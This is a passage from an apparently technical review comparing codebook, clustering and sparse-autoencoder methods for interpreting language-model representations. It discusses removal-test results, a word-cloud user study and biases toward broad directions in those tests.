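In the first version of Garg and colleagues' paper, CLVQ-VAE had the lowest accuracy after removal in three of four settings. The 2026 revision expanded the comparison to four language models and three datasets, and CLVQ-VAE had the lowest accuracy in five of the twelve settings. Hierarchical clustering had the lowest in three, the single-layer codebook in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each.

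The next table gives the probe's accuracy for three of the models. "Another code" means a code used elsewhere in the data but not assigned to the important word. The "strict" column is for a version of CLVQ-VAE whose decoder receives only codes, and the last column shows accuracy after removing ten features of a cross-layer sparse autoencoder. Lower accuracy means a larger effect.

| Model | Dataset | Before removal | Word's code | Another code | Word's code (strict) | Sparse autoencoder |
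|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 0.878 | 0.059 | 0.620 | 0.056 | 0.436 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.912 | 0.613 | 0.889 | 0.515 | 0.917 |
| | AG News | 0.728 | 0.099 | 0.286 | 0.107 | 0.328 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 0.825 | 0.531 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.466 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.900 | 0.737 | 0.861 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| | AG News | 0.746 | 0.649 | 0.737 | 0.744 | 0.334 |
| Qwen | Film reviews | 0.873 | 0.611 | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.873 |
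| | Toxic comments | 0.831 | 0.581 | 0.652 | 0.593 | 0.846 |
| | AG News | 0.888 | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.803 | 0.899 |

The "another code" column is the best evidence for the method. In eight of the nine settings, removing the important word's code did more damage than removing a different code. The codes therefore capture something specific to the sentence, although the comparison somewhat favours the method because Garg and colleagues preferred alternative codes far from the assigned one.

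#### A path around the codebook

The decoder in CLVQ-VAE also receives the encoder's output from before quantisation, so it can predict layer 12 well even if the codes leave out important information. The codes are therefore not a discrete bottleneck, even for the decoder.

The strict version prevents the decoder from seeing continuous features, and removing its codes had a smaller effect than removing the standard version's in seven of nine settings. With BERT on AG News, the probe's accuracy fell by 0.002, compared with 0.097 for the standard version. RoBERTa did better with the strict version on film reviews and toxic comments, but overall the method works best when its decoder can see continuous features. This casts doubt on the claim that the codes are useful because they are discrete.

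Garg and colleagues explain that the extra continuous path helps the codes stay distinct. The code vectors were more nearly parallel in the strict version than in the standard version in eight of nine settings. With RoBERTa on AG News, their average cosine similarity was 0.976 in the strict version and 0.906 in the standard one. Presumably the decoder can get general information about the text through the continuous path, so the codes don't all have to carry it.

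#### The word-cloud study

Garg and colleagues also tested whether people could use the codes. They chose 19 film reviews, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong predictions in each class, and made word clouds from the words that shared a code with each review's most important word. Fourteen people saw only the word clouds and guessed whether the model had predicted a positive or a negative review. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% of the time with hierarchical clustering. With CLVQ-VAE, they also agreed with one another more (a kappa of 0.86 versus 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) and were more confident.

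Like the user study by Peng and colleagues, this one measured performance rather than preference. The word clouds also helped explain mistakes. The cloud for one positive review, which praised two actors' impressions of other film stars, contained "fake", "parody" and "ripped". This suggests that the model treated praise for the impressions as a complaint about unoriginality.

Each method received 266 answers, but the 14 people mostly gave the same answer to the same cloud, so the effective sample is close to 19 reviews. The percentages correspond to about 15 of the 19 reviews with CLVQ-VAE and about 10 with clustering. The study also didn't include the single-layer codebook or a sparse autoencoder, so the advantage can't be attributed to either the codes or the use of two layers.

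People may also have succeeded because the codes already contained the model's answer. In a film review that was negative overall, the word "entertainment" got a code that occurred in negative reviews 91% of the time, while in a positive review it got one that occurred in positive reviews 97% of the time. By layer 8, the model has mixed information from the whole sentence into its representation of each word. A code that amounts to "a word in a positive review" makes the prediction easy to guess, but it doesn't explain why the model classified the review as positive.

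### A codebook compared with clustering

Yu and colleagues' method, VQLC, is simpler. It trains a 400-entry codebook on the last layer of a language model and reconstructs that layer from the codes alone. To test a code, they average the encoder outputs assigned to it, remove the direction of that average from the vector the model uses for its decision, and measure the change in the model's confidence. This avoids the problem with the probe because it measures the model's own output.

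The table gives the change in confidence after removal, so higher is better.

| Model | Dataset | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | AG News | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| | Film reviews | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 | AG News | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| | Film reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
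| Qwen | AG News | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| | Film reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |
| BERT | AG News | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| | Film reviews | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 |

VQLC came first in six of the nine settings in the main results, which leave out BERT. With BERT, it came first in one of three settings, and K-means came first in the other two. Four of VQLC's seven wins were by 0.004 or less. The other three were clearer, and came with Llama 2 on film reviews and toxic comments and with Qwen on film reviews.

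Yu and colleagues also report that VQLC has the highest average over all twelve settings. The averages, calculated from the table, are about 0.339 for VQLC, 0.333 for hierarchical clustering and 0.308 for K-means. Two thirds of VQLC's lead over K-means comes from one setting, BERT on AG News, where K-means did unusually badly.

VQLC's practical advantage over hierarchical clustering is much clearer. VQLC processed 500,000 word vectors in about 9 minutes with 2.5 GB of memory. Hierarchical clustering took 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors, needed 229 GB for 200,000 and failed on larger sets. K-means was slightly faster than VQLC, at about 7 minutes, but used 17.5 GB. Running K-means on small batches would probably remove most of that memory difference.

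#### K-means as a vector quantiser

Even outperforming K-means by a large margin wouldn't show that discrete codes help, because K-means produces discrete codes too. It starts with $K$ centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats the last two steps. The final centres form a codebook, and the number of a vector's nearest centre is its code. VQLC and CLVQ-VAE update their codebook vectors with a moving average of the vectors assigned to them, which is a gradual version of the same procedure. Hierarchical clustering also produces a finite set of groups.

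The comparison is therefore between ways of building a codebook. VQLC differs from K-means mainly in that it uses an encoder to reshape the vectors first, and in how it chooses the starting codes. The starting codes alone can matter more than the choice of method. With Qwen on AG News, Yu and colleagues got 0.195 with their usual starting codes and 0.226 with random ones, while the three methods in the table differ by 0.008.

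K-means averages the language model's own vectors, whereas VQLC averages its encoder's outputs and then removes the resulting direction from the model's vectors. Removing that direction makes sense only if the encoder leaves directions mostly unchanged.

To test whether discreteness matters, one could keep the encoder fixed and change only the quantisation step, as Bubeck and colleagues did with medical images. For CLVQ-VAE, one could remove the direction of the important word's encoder output, once before the codebook lookup and once after it. If both removals had the same effect, the codebook would not have made the explanation more faithful, though it would still be useful as a list that people can inspect.

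### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main alternative that keeps continuous values. An SAE has a large dictionary of features and describes each activation vector with a few of them, each with its own strength:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty on the sum of the strengths in $h$ keeps most features off. The target $\hat{y}$ can be the same layer or a later one. Garg and colleagues used 24,576 SAE features for BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, compared with 400 codes. A word gets one code but can have several SAE features, such as a strong one for praise and a weak one for acting.

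An SAE's feature strengths let it express degrees and combinations that a single code can't. But a reader has many more features to learn and has to decide how strong a feature must be to count as present, the difficulty Tamkin and colleagues raised about ordinary networks.

The better method in removal tests depends heavily on the language model. CLVQ-VAE beat the cross-layer SAE in 10 of 12 settings, including all six with Qwen and Llama 2. The SAE did better with BERT on film reviews and AG News. On AG News, the best SAE reduced the probe's accuracy to 0.266, while CLVQ-VAE reduced it only to 0.649. Removing just one feature of the cross-layer SAE still reduced accuracy to 0.307, so the difference isn't due to the SAE tests removing ten features at once.

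The SAE's settings also matter. In the first version of the paper, SAEs with 2,048 and 4,096 features left BERT's accuracy on film reviews at about 0.87, while CLVQ-VAE did much better by lowering it to 0.669. In the revision, the SAE had far more features, and the test removed ten of them and used the weights that detect a feature instead of those that write it to the output. The SAE then lowered accuracy to 0.466, a better result than CLVQ-VAE's 0.531.

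Garg and colleagues suggest that SAEs do badly with Qwen and Llama 2 because the SAEs split a concept across many features, so that removing a few leaves the rest. A second type of SAE gave mostly similar results, although removing ten of its features lowered accuracy with Qwen on toxic comments by 16%.

#### One feature against one code

Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with published SAEs for a newer Qwen model and for Gemma 3. In their main comparison, they grouped words by their strongest SAE feature, averaged the activation vectors in each group, and removed the direction of that average. With Qwen, VQLC had a larger effect than the SAE on all three datasets.

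This procedure turns the SAE into another vector quantiser, because it keeps only the identity of the strongest feature. It discards that feature's strength and all the other features, which are what distinguish an SAE from a codebook. Yu and colleagues present the comparison as complementary rather than competitive. They also tried a more natural test, setting the SAE's strongest features to zero and decoding the result. The table gives the change in confidence for both tests.

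| Model | Dataset | VQLC | Average for the strongest feature | Strongest feature off | Five strongest off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | AG News | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| | Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 | AG News | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| | Film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

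VQLC still had the largest effect in four of the six rows. Switching off SAE features had a larger effect with Gemma 3 on AG News, even when Yu and colleagues switched off only one, and a slightly larger effect with Qwen on toxic comments when they switched off five. On the toxic comments, however, removing VQLC's direction changed the predicted class for 57% of comments, compared with 28% for switching off the five features.

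#### Features that change with the random seed

Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different sets of features. SAEs therefore have the same retraining problem as learned codebooks.

The scores reported by Garg and colleagues suggest that codebooks may vary less across seeds than SAEs in some settings. With RoBERTa on film reviews, the probe's accuracy after removal had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.166 for the SAE and 0.001 for CLVQ-VAE. But with RoBERTa on toxic comments, the standard deviation was 0.002 for the SAE and 0.042 for CLVQ-VAE.

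These numbers measure only the size of the effect, so two codebooks could both reduce accuracy to 0.059 and still group the words differently. Comparing the codebooks would require the matching procedure described earlier for retrained VQ-VAEs, with words in place of stretches of signal. The same procedure would work for SAE features, so one could compare the stability of the two methods.

### Broad and specific directions

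All these removal tests favour broad directions over specific ones. Removing a direction from a vector takes away a share of the vector's squared length equal to the squared cosine between the two. That share is 81% for a cosine of 0.9 and 4% for a cosine of 0.2. The average of many sentence vectors includes whatever those sentences have in common, so it usually has a high cosine with each of them. The direction for a specific feature, such as praise for the acting, normally has a much lower cosine.

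Suppose a review has the vector $(4, 1)$, and the classifier adds the two coordinates to get a score of 5. The first coordinate stands for a generally positive tone and the second for praise of the acting. Removing the tone leaves a score of 1, while removing the praise leaves 4. The explanation "this review is positive" would therefore do better on the test than "this review praises the acting", although the second is more informative.

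CLVQ-VAE's results with RoBERTa on AG News show signs of this effect. The code vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.906, so removing one typically removes about 82% of another's squared length. Removing the right code lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.63, but removing a different code lowered it by 0.44, so about 70% of the drop didn't depend on choosing the right code.

The drop in accuracy when a code is removed is a poor guide to how finely a codebook should divide up concepts. With 50 codes instead of 400, each code has to cover eight times as many words on average and should be much less specific. Yet for RoBERTa on film reviews, removing a code reduced accuracy to 0.077 with 50 codes and to 0.061 with 400. With 800 codes, accuracy fell only to 0.121. Yu and colleagues found little difference for VQLC between 200, 400 and 800 codes.

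The same bias may explain part of VQLC's advantage over SAEs. On AG News with Qwen, VQLC had 399 groups of words and the SAE had 1,834, so each VQLC average covered over four times as many words. In the same setting, removing the average vector for the strongest SAE feature changed the model's confidence by 0.338, but switching off the feature itself changed it by only 0.030. The average evidently contained much more than the feature that defined the group. Gemma 3 had the opposite result on AG News, so breadth can't be the only factor.

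A fairer test would compare directions that remove the same share of the vector's length. Researchers could also check whether people can use the codes to tell apart two inputs of the same class, which a broad code would not allow. A heartbeat codebook with one code for "normal" and one for "arrhythmia" could do very well in a removal test but give a cardiologist no information beyond the prediction.
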